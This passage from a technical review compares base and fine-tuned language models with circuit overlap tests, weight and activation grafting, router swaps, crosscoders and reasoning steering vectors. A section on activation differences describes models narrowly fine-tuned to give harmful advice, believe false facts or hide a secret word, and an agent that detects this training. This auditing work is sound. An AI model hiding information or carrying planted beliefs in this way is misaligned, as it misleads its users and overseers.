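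Researchers would therefore also need prompts on which the two supposed mechanisms give different answers, as in the cue task. If the circuits make different errors on these prompts, and each explains some of the intact model's errors, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms. If they make the same errors, they are more likely two descriptions of one mechanism.

### Overlap that came from breaking ties

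High overlap can also be an artefact. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Atomic tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while compositional tasks combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r" from the same facts.

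One study compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. It ranked each model's attention heads by how many selected connections passed through them and kept the top ten. The overlap between the two lists was 0.666 for proofs that both models got right, which suggests that the models use many of the same heads.

However, many heads had equal scores, and the procedure broke ties by head number. Suppose the same 50 heads tie for ten places in both models. Choosing the lowest-numbered ten gives an overlap of 1, while choosing at random gives about 0.11. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, with no change to the circuits or scores. With an attribution method that produced no ties in the top ten, the overlap was 0.006, about what would be expected by chance.

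They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer, type of component and role in the two kinds of task. The overlap was 0.163, against a chance level of 0.155. A baseline is also needed to judge how reliable repeated extractions from one model are. These extractions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model.

### Components that only combined proofs need

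Despite these problems, the circuits contained useful information. For each compositional task, Sheng and Fu identified "bridge nodes", the components of its circuit that were absent from the circuits of the corresponding atomic tasks. In the sparse model after reinforcement learning, removing the bridge nodes lowered accuracy on the five compositional tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94.0%, while accuracy on the corresponding atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

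A difference between two circuits therefore predicted which behaviour would get worse, which is much better evidence than an overlap figure. But this is only a single dissociation, so compositional proofs may simply be more fragile. Sheng and Fu also compared bridge nodes with other components of the same type, layer and selection score, and the group that did more selective harm varied by task.

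Another of their controls makes the role of bridge nodes less clear. In a sparse model, they kept only the components of the relevant atomic circuits and ablated everything else, including any bridge nodes. The model still predicted correctly on compositional tasks 92% of the time, compared with 72% when they kept atomic circuits from the wrong tasks and 33% when they kept random components. The two experiments used different procedures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the atomic circuits can handle much of a compositional task by themselves and that bridge nodes matter more when the rest of the model is running.

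Bridge nodes were also most common in the models that gained most from reinforcement learning. In two versions of the experiment, models that had first learned both kinds of task gained 25 and 31 percentage points on compositional proofs, and bridge nodes made up 34% and 16% of their circuits. In the other models, they made up at most 5.4%. This association rests on only two groups of models. The skill was narrow, since accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.5% when the proofs contained a different pattern of irrelevant facts.

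### Minimum controls for comparing two models

The same tests can be adapted to a base model and its fine-tuned version. They are expensive, as the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time in fairly small models. A claim that two models use different circuits needs at least the following:

1. **Repeated extraction.** Researchers should extract several circuits from each model, using the same method and settings but fresh prompts. The overlap between models has to be clearly lower than the overlap within each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
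2. **A chance level.** Every overlap figure needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size. If components have equal scores, researchers should break ties at random.
3. **Edge-level evaluation.** Each circuit should perform the task when only its own edges carry clean information. The circuits should also be similar in size and faithfulness, since a larger circuit may transfer better for that reason alone.
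4. **Transfer in both directions.** Researchers should run each model's list of edges in the other model, with that model's own weights. If both lists work in both models, the structural difference is not evidence of different mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues did this with heads when they ran Goat's circuit in the original Llama and accuracy rose.
5. **Selective ablation.** Removing the parts found only in one model's circuit should harm the behaviour in that model much more than in the other. It should also do more harm than removing similar parts at random, and should mostly spare other behaviours.
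6. **A positive control.** The same procedure should detect a difference between two models that researchers already know to use different components. Otherwise, successful transfer may only mean that the test is too weak.

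## Exchanging activations and weights between models

Even when two models' circuits reliably differ, comparing them does not show whether training changed a component or the information that reaches it. In an exchange experiment, researchers take an activation or some weights from one model, the donor, and put them in the matching place in another, the host. These experiments address the question most directly because they can vary the component or its input while holding the other fixed.

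An activation depends on the donor component's weights and on everything the donor model computed before that point, so inserting it into the host model transfers the effects of both. If the host instead receives the component's weights, it runs the component on its own residual stream, so any change in the component's output comes from the weights.

### Four combinations of weights and inputs

Suppose a base model scores 0 on some behaviour, and copying one component's output from the fine-tuned model raises the score to 10. The copied output reflects both the component's fine-tuned weights and the input it received in the fine-tuned model. To test these separately, researchers can give the base model's component the fine-tuned weights and let it read its usual input, or keep its original weights and feed it the fine-tuned model's residual stream. The rest of the base model stays the same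 throughout.

| New weights, old input | Old weights, new input | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | The change in the component's own weights is responsible |
| 0 | 10 | The component could already do this, and the change lies in what reaches it |
| 0 | 0 | The behaviour needs both changes, or the exchanged parts do not fit together |
| 10 | 10 | Either change is enough by itself |

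Real results usually fall between these extremes, and each change's share then depends on the order in which we make the changes. Copying the activation alone gives the same 10 in every row, which is why transplanting Goat's value fetchers into Llama could not show which weights had changed.

For an attention head, even the top row does not show whether the query-key or the value-output weights are responsible. Grafting each pair of matrices separately would help determine this.

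### Late layers with another model's early layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, treated the late layers as the component and tested all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and a fine-tuned model. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the late layers start at layer 19 of 32. Zhou gave both models the same text and found the first point where they chose different next tokens. The score was the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Zhou then measured how much the score rose when the fine-tuned late layers replaced the base ones, first with the base model's early layers and then with the fine-tuned model's.

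| Fine-tuned model | Rise after base early layers | Rise after its own early layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers work just as well on input from a model without this fine-tuning, so their effect comes from their own weights. The late layers of the instruction-tuned models, however, lose more than two thirds of their effect without the early layers they were trained with. One therefore cannot tell from the size of a change in late layers whether it depends on changes in earlier layers.

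These models differ in many ways besides their subject, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two LoRA fine-tunes learned identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. The prompts asked for the format in ordinary words in one fine-tune and with a meaningless code such as "::DAX::" in the other. Both produced the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but with the codes, the late layers depended more on their own early layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The shift had the same direction in all six pairs of runs.

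A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already recognise a request for JSON, but must learn what "::DAX::" means before the late layers can act on it. However, in two of the three Llama runs with codes, the late layers still worked better after the base model's early layers, though by a smaller margin than in the matching runs with ordinary words.

The experiment separates the effect of changed weights from the effect of changed input, but it does not separate routing from content within the late layers, because those layers contain both attention heads and MLP blocks.

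### Transplanting a head and copying its output

Dahiya and Blondin moved both the weights and the output of the name-suppressing head in Pythia, which allows a closer comparison. The host was an early checkpoint that prefers the wrong name, and the donor was the same model at the end of training. To transplant the weights, they copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices and its own biases. They then ran the early model normally.

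| Model | Logit gap before → after | Share of the total improvement | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 → 0.849 | 35.3% | 31.7% → 68.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 → 1.876 | 67.9% | 29.3% → 89.3% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 → 0.984 | 40.5% | 36.3% → 81.0% |

The logit gap is positive when the model prefers the correct name. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the improvement, so whether mature weights help depends on which heads are transplanted.

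For the activation graft, Dahiya and Blondin recorded the mature head's output on each prompt and inserted it into the early model. This raised the logit gap by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model. A control head with output of similar size changed it by 0.013 and −0.351. The graft therefore had a specific effect, but a much smaller one than the transplant, which raised the gap by 1.602 and 2.578. The graft recovered about 13% and 20% of the total improvement.

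We might have expected the reverse, since the copied output also benefits from the mature model's better early layers. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two results as answers to different questions and do not explain the gap. One possibility is that the transplanted head adjusts its output to the early model's residual stream, while the copied output suits only the mature model. Either way, the transplant shows that the early model already contained enough information about the repeated name for the mature head to use, and mainly lacked such a head.

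The early head also differed from the mature one in more than strength. Multiplying its output by 16 moved the logit gap in the 160M model only from −0.753 to −0.535, and accuracy stayed below 50%. This fits the head's attention pattern, since it hardly attends to the repeated name and amplifying its output cannot add the missing information.

Where the head attends depends on other components as well as on its own weights. In the mature 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP block's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, and the head's attention to the repeated name fell from 0.93 to 0.68. When they changed only what the head received directly from that block, its attention did not change, so the information evidently reaches the head through other components.

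At 410M, Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted eight heads that promote the correct name. Together with the suppressing head, these recovered 88.1% of the improvement, which suggests that most of what the later training contributed to this behaviour lies in the weights of a few heads.

### Changed weights upstream of important activations

The two kinds of exchange can also point to entirely different components. *Weight Patching* applied both to pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models that had to follow instructions such as answering in capital letters. It measured how far an exchange moved the base model's residual stream in the direction that, in the tuned model, separates prompts with the instruction from prompts without it.

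Copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly identified individual MLP neurons in early layers. Removing the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of that performance. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

The heads therefore seem to pass on a signal that the early neurons produce. Tracing back from the 20 highest-ranked heads in Llama-3.2-3B often led to the same neurons the weight exchange had found. Over six tasks, the overlap averaged 0.54 for the best-matching head and 0.35 for all 20. The heads in the tuned model also attended more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did.

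The test may understate how much the heads themselves changed. It copied only a head's query and output matrices, because heads in some models share their key and value matrices. An improvement in the keys or values would not have counted towards any head.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a similar separation in models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In two model families with published checkpoints from each training stage, supervised fine-tuning changed these judgments. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching, and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Exchanging activations gave a different location. From the middle of the network onwards, activations transferred the change at the positions after the text, where the question appears, but not at positions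 in the text itself.

The changed weights and the decisive activations can be in different places, because exchanging weights shows where training made a difference, while exchanging activations shows where the effects of that difference later pass through. A researcher who exchanged only activations might wrongly conclude that training had altered the middle layers.

### How a model retrieves a newly learned fact

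In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) extended weight grafting so that the weights can change from one token to the next. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the pretrained version of each model, switching to the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens.

Varying which tokens used the fine-tuned weights revealed two pathways. In the first, called enrichment, the model uses the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name. These weights add information about the co-star to the residual stream, and the pretrained weights extract it at later tokens. In the second, called recall, the model processes the name with the pretrained weights and uses the fine-tuned weights only at the last token before the answer, where they retrieve the co-star.

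Sometimes one pathway was enough. Using the fine-tuned weights in both restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else left it near zero. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT2-XL and Pythia. GPT2-XL also did fairly well without fine-tuned weights at the last token, so it probably extracts some facts earlier in the sentence.

The enrichment and recall pathways correspond to different explanations of how the pretrained and fine-tuned models differ. In enrichment, the components that extract the answer are unchanged from pretraining but receive new information. In recall, fine-tuning changes those components, and they work on the pretrained model's representation of the name.

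Nief and colleagues then examined the recall pathway. They trained a "relation model" on the facts to be tested, and a "task model" on sentences of the same form but with each pair of actors in the opposite order from the test. Because language models that learn "A starred with B" often fail to learn "B starred with A", this training did not teach the task model the tested facts.

The first experiment grafted parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting only the attention output matrices and the MLP blocks worked nearly as well as grafting all the attention and MLP weights. The relation model's query, key and value matrices added little because the task model already had suitable ones.

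The next host was the pretrained model, which had learned neither the facts nor the form of the sentences. With this host, recall also required the task model's attention weights at both the actor's name and the last token. The relation model's output matrices and MLP blocks could then supply the facts.

Learning the task changed the attention weights, which helped bring the right information to the last token, while learning a particular fact changed how later parts of the model turned that information into a name. By this account, a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version differ in both routing and components. Two models fine-tuned on different casts for the same films would differ mainly in their output matrices and MLP blocks.

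Nief and colleagues grouped the value matrix with the queries and keys, so their division does not exactly match the one between routing and content. The value matrix affects the information an attention head moves, not the positions it attends to, so some of what they call task-specific attention may be a change of content.

Their result also differs from the finding of an earlier ablation study by Geva and colleagues that removing attention harmed factual recall more than removing MLP blocks did. The two findings are compatible because swapping weights removes only what fine-tuning added, while removing attention takes away every means of bringing information to the last token, including those the model had before fine-tuning.

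The invented facts all followed a few sentence templates. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each. The same two places in the prompt were enough for nearly the full effect, although each pathway alone was weaker.

### Finding and grafting a span of layers

Testing every component is slow, so knowing which ones to test first would help. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for layers whose place in the network's overall organisation had shifted. They studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each set containing a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained version.

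The search relies on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two parts of a network represent the same text. At each part, the researchers compute a similarity K(i,j) between the activations at every pair of tokens i and j, after subtracting averages. CKA then compares the two sets of similarities:

CKA(X, Y) = [sum over i, j of K_X(i,j) × K_Y(i,j)] / √( [sum of K_X(i,j)²] × [sum of K_Y(i,j)²] )

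CKA is 1 if the tokens are arranged the same way in both parts, apart from rotation or scaling. Lee and colleagues applied CKA to every pair of 11 measuring points in each layer, then used a technique from brain research to place the points on a single axis, with those that have similar CKA patterns close together. Finally, they aligned the axes of the base and reasoning models and measured how far each layer had moved.

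The axes had similar overall shapes, but in each pair one continuous span, covering 15% to 35% of the layers, had shifted more than the rest. The average shift inside the span was 1.29 to 2.69 times the shift outside it. The layers in the span were not the ones whose weights had changed most. Over twelve comparisons, the median correlation between a layer's shift and the size of its weight change was −0.014.

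CKA alone is weak evidence about function. If two parts have the same activations except that the first two coordinates are swapped, their CKA is 1, but a later component that reads only the first coordinate would receive different input from each. A layer can also move along the axis without any change to its weights, because its activations depend on earlier layers and its position depends on its similarity to every other layer.

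Lee and colleagues therefore tested the spans by grafting. They copied all the weights in the span from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned model, without further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, a set of 87 competition problems, by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and by 5.1 points on AIME 2025. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but two of the six models scored slightly lower on AIME 2024.

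The position of the graft mattered. Grafts of the same width that did not overlap the span lowered accuracy on average, and they preserved 82.2% of the answers the host already got right, compared with 91.9% for grafts from the span. Grafts from the layers with the largest weight changes did worse than grafts from the span in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

Because the researchers had used the MATH-87 problems to find the spans, they also tested the grafts on the remaining 413 problems from the same collection. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five models and fell by 1 point in the sixth.

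Some of the gain may come from longer answers, since reasoning models write out more steps and the grafts made the hosts do the same. Forcing five of the original hosts to keep writing did not consistently produce the same improvement, although on MATH-87 it worked better than the graft for two of the five.

The success of the grafts suggests that the weights in the span contribute to the difference in behavior and do not merely respond to changes elsewhere. However, a span of whole layers contains query and key matrices as well as value and output matrices and MLP blocks, and a graft could succeed by improving any of them. Grafting whole layers therefore locates the difference without separating routing from content.

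A natural next step would be to repeat the graft twice, first with only the query and key matrices and then with everything else in the span. If the query and key matrices produced most of the gain, that would support the routing explanation. No gain from them would be harder to interpret, because new attention patterns may help only when the heads also carry new content.

### Exchanging routers in mixture-of-experts models

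Mixture-of-experts models seem to offer an easier test, because their routers and experts have separate weights. Researchers at Xiaomi had a practical reason to run it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two of the company's models, describes how work became badly distributed among the experts during reinforcement learning with a trainable router. In one layer with 384 experts, the share receiving less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps.

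To find the cause, the researchers put the original router weights back into the step-20 model and kept everything else. The load became balanced again, and benchmark performance did not change. They then froze the router for the main training run, and performance still improved.

So the changes to the router's weights had spoiled the balance without affecting what the model could do, and reinforcement learning could make progress without them. This is good evidence against the idea that such training works mainly by adjusting the router. The evidence is limited because the researchers restored the router in only one checkpoint, and a frozen router can still choose different experts if its input from earlier layers changes. Attention heads could also attend to different positions. The result therefore applies to the router's weights and does not show how the routing itself changed.

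*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about an audio language model trained with reinforcement learning. In the upper layers, the router weights changed about three times as much as the expert weights, and the paper takes this as a sign that training changed the routing but not the experts' knowledge. But the size of a change is not a reliable measure of its importance. In MiMo, restoring the old router undid a large shift in load without affecting benchmarks, and in Lee and colleagues' models, the size of a layer's weight change did not predict its shift. Restoring the old routers in the trained audio model would be a much better test of the paper's conclusion.

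The choice of experts can still strongly affect an answer, even if a particular round of training improved the model by other means. *RouteVerify* (2026) swapped routing across all of a model's expert layers, without changing its weights, in a task that involved checking steps of reasoning. In all nine checkpoints tested, this shifted the model's judgment more than random changes of the same size did, although the evidence for one checkpoint was marginal.

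Whether training changes a model through its router may depend on the training method. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning sent many tokens to different experts. ExpertCondenser, an alternative method, left the routing almost unchanged but altered the experts' outputs more. According to *Router Prior Bias* (2026), some widely used training tools switch off router training after pretraining. Two models with the same base could therefore learn similar tasks in different ways just because their developers used different settings.

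### Mismatched parts and misleading hybrids

Even if a part does exactly what the researchers suspect, it may fail when transplanted because the host model represents information in a form the part cannot use. The risk is smaller for a base model and its fine-tuned version than for unrelated models. Zhou tested for one simple mismatch, a rotation of the entire residual stream. Correcting for this barely changed the average dependence on early layers, which went from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. *Representational Inertia* found that fine-tuned models can still process their base model's activations when these are inserted at middle layers, and that this can restore the base model's behaviour.

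Other hybrids seem to work less well. Some of Nief and colleagues' grafted models gave most of their probability to common words such as "the" where a name should follow, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely tokens. A low score in such a hybrid may mean that mixing the weights disrupted the model's predictions in general, not that the missing weights contained the fact.

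A successful hybrid can be misleading too, because it may work differently from both parent models. In three of Lee and colleagues' models, the graft led to correct answers on AIME problems that both the host and the donor had failed. In one of the three, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 7.5 points even though the graft left the host's predictions less like the donor's than grafts elsewhere did. It is hard to argue that this graft helped by transferring the donor's method.

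Small test sets make such cases look more impressive than they are. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied selected weight matrices between two versions of Microsoft's Phi model. In one setting, the host solved 6% of the problems, the donor 8% and the hybrid 12%, which the paper counts as a recovery of 300%. The test had only 50 problems, so the three models solved three, four and six of them. This was also the best result from five settings with different numbers of copied matrices, so chance could easily explain the gain.

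The host also affects how much a donor seems to contribute. Lee and colleagues took the same seven layers from successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B during reasoning training and inserted them into its base model. On MATH-87, the gain reached 14.6 points with weights from step 20,000 but fell to 6.9 and 8.0 points with weights from the last two checkpoints. The donor's own accuracy on AIME had risen by 13 to 18 points since step 12,000. The later weights may have come to depend on changes outside the seven layers, which the base model lacked.

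Exchanges in the two directions can therefore give different answers. Lee and colleagues tested a medical model and the general model its developers had started from. Copying six layers from the medical model into the general one raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Copying the general model's versions of those layers into the medical one should have undone some of its training, but accuracy went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a change well within the margin of error. The medical model could do without its own six layers, presumably because its other layers had learned enough to compensate. If the researchers had run only the second exchange, they would have concluded that these layers had nothing to do with medicine.

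## Describing and rebuilding the difference between two models

Swapping activations or weights between two models can show where they differ without showing what the swapped numbers represent. Some researchers therefore describe the difference by listing the concepts that only one of the models represents. Others try to reproduce a fine-tuned model's behaviour by making a few simple additions to its base model. If this works, the base model probably already had most of the necessary parts.

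### One dictionary for two models

Single neurons make poor entries for such a list, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks behind the features that Li and Subramani ablated, split a model's activations into units that are easier to interpret. An SAE's encoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of numbers f1, f2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions:

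h ≈ b + f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + …

A feature is one of these directions together with the number that sets its strength. If f7 is above zero mainly in text about refusing requests, researchers label feature 7 "refusal". Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. By mid-2024, researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters.

A feature is part of what the residual stream contains at one layer, not a component. Several attention heads and MLP blocks may have helped to write it.

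If researchers train a separate SAE on each of two models, feature 7 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 7 in the other. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Its encoder takes both models' activations on the same token and produces a single list of feature values. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the fine-tuned model's.

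If only one model uses a feature, its direction for the other model should shrink to zero. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

relative norm = ½ × [1 + (fine-tuned length − base length) / (larger of the two)]

A value of 1 means that the feature contributes only to the fine-tuned model, and 0 means only to the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version and classed features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

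### How a sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive

The original crosscoder keeps few features active by adding an L1 penalty to its training loss. For each feature, the penalty is the feature's value times the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty produces false chat-only features.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 4 to the chat model's activation and 2 to the base model's, along the same direction. The crosscoder rebuilds an amount p of the first contribution and q of the second. If the penalty has a weight of 4, the loss is

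(4 − p)² + (2 − q)² + 4(p + q)

For the base model, the loss is 8 for a perfect reconstruction (q = 2), 5 for a partial one (q = 1), and 4 for none (q = 0). The crosscoder therefore sets q to 0 and p to 2. This makes the relative norm 1, so the feature counts as chat-only. Without the penalty, the relative norm would be 0.75, because the base model represents the concept at half the chat model's strength.

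The second problem, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1, incur the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a real crosscoder.

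To detect both errors, they find the multiple of a supposedly exclusive feature that best fits each model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A truly exclusive feature should give a ratio near 0. The first example gives 0.5, so the feature is also present in the base model.

They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not penalize long directions, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the limited places instead of one.

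Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder classed 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the check. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

The BatchTopK features also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. They tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms in two halves. The more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap near the start of the response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not identify the features with the most effect. Neither dictionary was complete. Over whole responses, adding all of a crosscoder's features closed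 only 59% of the gap.

### When an exclusive feature is not a new one

Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. One was strongly active on "When were you scared?" and much less active on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model's own experiences. Others responded to false statements by the user or to different kinds of request that the model should refuse. About 40% were mainly active on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

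Even a correctly classified chat-only feature may be an old one with a new trigger. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish such a feature from a new one. Suppose the base model has a direction for refusal, which is active when a story describes someone declining a request. After chat training, the same direction is also active when a user asks for something harmful. The base model's activations on those requests do not contain the direction, so the crosscoder needs a feature that contributes only to the chat model. The check for false exclusives would not help, because it tests the feature only on tokens where the feature is active. Yet the direction and the components that read it could both predate chat training, which may have changed only the routing that activates them.

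Newer crosscoders find more exclusive features, but calling those features exclusive requires even more care. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features, so it uses a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In a comparison of a Qwen model with a Llama model, this version found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. But the method assumes this exclusivity, because it prevents a reserved feature from contributing to the other model. Researchers still have to check whether the other model represents the same concept.

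Failing to find an exclusive feature is also weak evidence. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature linked to the new behaviour in only four or five of them, depending on the setting. The paper's own method, which reserves capacity for differences, succeeded on all ten. Ciaperoni and colleagues caution that a feature may change through general drift during further training, so they recommend placebo controls to show that a change is specific to the training in question.

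### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A simpler method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this for 33 models, each fine-tuned to have one unusual property. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others gave harmful advice, expressed a preference for cats or avoided revealing a secret word. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

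The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations. To interpret this average, they first inserted it into a model's activations on a neutral prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were related to the fine-tuning data. They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began writing about cakes.

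An AI agent was given these results and had to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences identified it in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. To test this, the researchers took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

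Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the trace. With equal amounts of ordinary and fine-tuning text, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. In a Llama model, one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents was enough to remove the trace, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The readability of a trace therefore depends heavily on how uniform the training data was, and it is a poor measure of how much the model changed.

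A readable trace does not show that training built a new component. The average difference in activations is roughly a constant addition to the residual stream, and a small change to the weights of almost any earlier component could produce it. The later components that turn it into words about cakes may be unchanged, since the original model could already write about cakes. Adding the difference to the original model's activations would test this. If that model also began to write about baking, its later components could already use the difference. The test would not show whether the difference came from a component with a new function or from an old one with a slightly different output.

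### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Changes in how a model organises a long answer are hard to describe with a list of features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to construct the difference instead. They hypothesised that a base model can already carry out individual reasoning steps, such as checking a result, and that reasoning training mainly teaches it when to use them.

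They first sorted each reasoning model's steps into types. They collected its answers to 12,102 exam questions, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained an SAE on the averages. The final SAEs had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence. Another language model named the types from examples, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers".

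SAEs can learn different features each time they are trained, so Venhoff and colleagues trained one of theirs five times. On average, 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier research on large SAEs. A person also independently labelled the 15 features of one model, and these labels agreed fully with the automatic ones for eight features and partly for six.

Next, they trained one vector for each type of step. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's answers and noted every token where the base model would have predicted a different one. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a type of step. They then trained that type's vector so that adding it to the base model's residual stream made the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network set the strength of each addition, and the base model's weights did not change.

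At every token, the hybrid model compares the base model's prediction with the reasoning model's. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to select a type of step, and the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model, which then chooses the token.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models this recovered:

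recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of maths problems. Four of the reasoning models, called Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), had been through RL only. Four others were distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1 by training on its answers, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had been through SFT and then RL. The table covers MATH500, a set of competition problems, and gives recovery on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, for comparison.

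| Reasoning model | Training | Base → hybrid → reasoning model, MATH500 | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3 → 36.2 → 36.6 | 95% | 83% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1 → 55.2 → 58.6 | 83% | 71% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9 → 75.7 → 87.6 | 50% | 88% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 | 60% | 94% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 → 68.1 → 93.4 | 6% | −3% | 12.0% |
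| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 → 33.1 → 94.0 | 1% | −3% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4 → 69.5 → 97.0 | 18% | 22% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 | 15% | 32% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 | 14% | 29% | 22.7% |

The paper's headline recovery figures are about 76% for the RL models and 11% for the distilled ones. Averaging across all three problem sets lowers the distilled figure to about 8%. The hybrids steered roughly 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs.

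Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. They argue that the vectors must explain the contrast, since the two groups of reasoning models perform similarly. But the smaller models do not perform similarly. ORZ-1.5B scores 58.6% on MATH500 and R1-Distill-1.5B scores 93.4%, and the two also have different base models.

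The comparison at 32 billion parameters is much better, because all three reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored within three points of each other. The hybrid gained 20.7 points with the RL model and about 5.4 with each of the other two. So there is still a real difference between the training methods, though the evidence for it comes mainly from one base model.

Part of the gap may also come from the prompts rather than from training. The prompts asked the reasoning models to think step by step, but asked the base and hybrid models only for an answer. Some of what the vectors recovered may be the benefit of writing out the steps.

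### Whether the reasoning model does too much of the work

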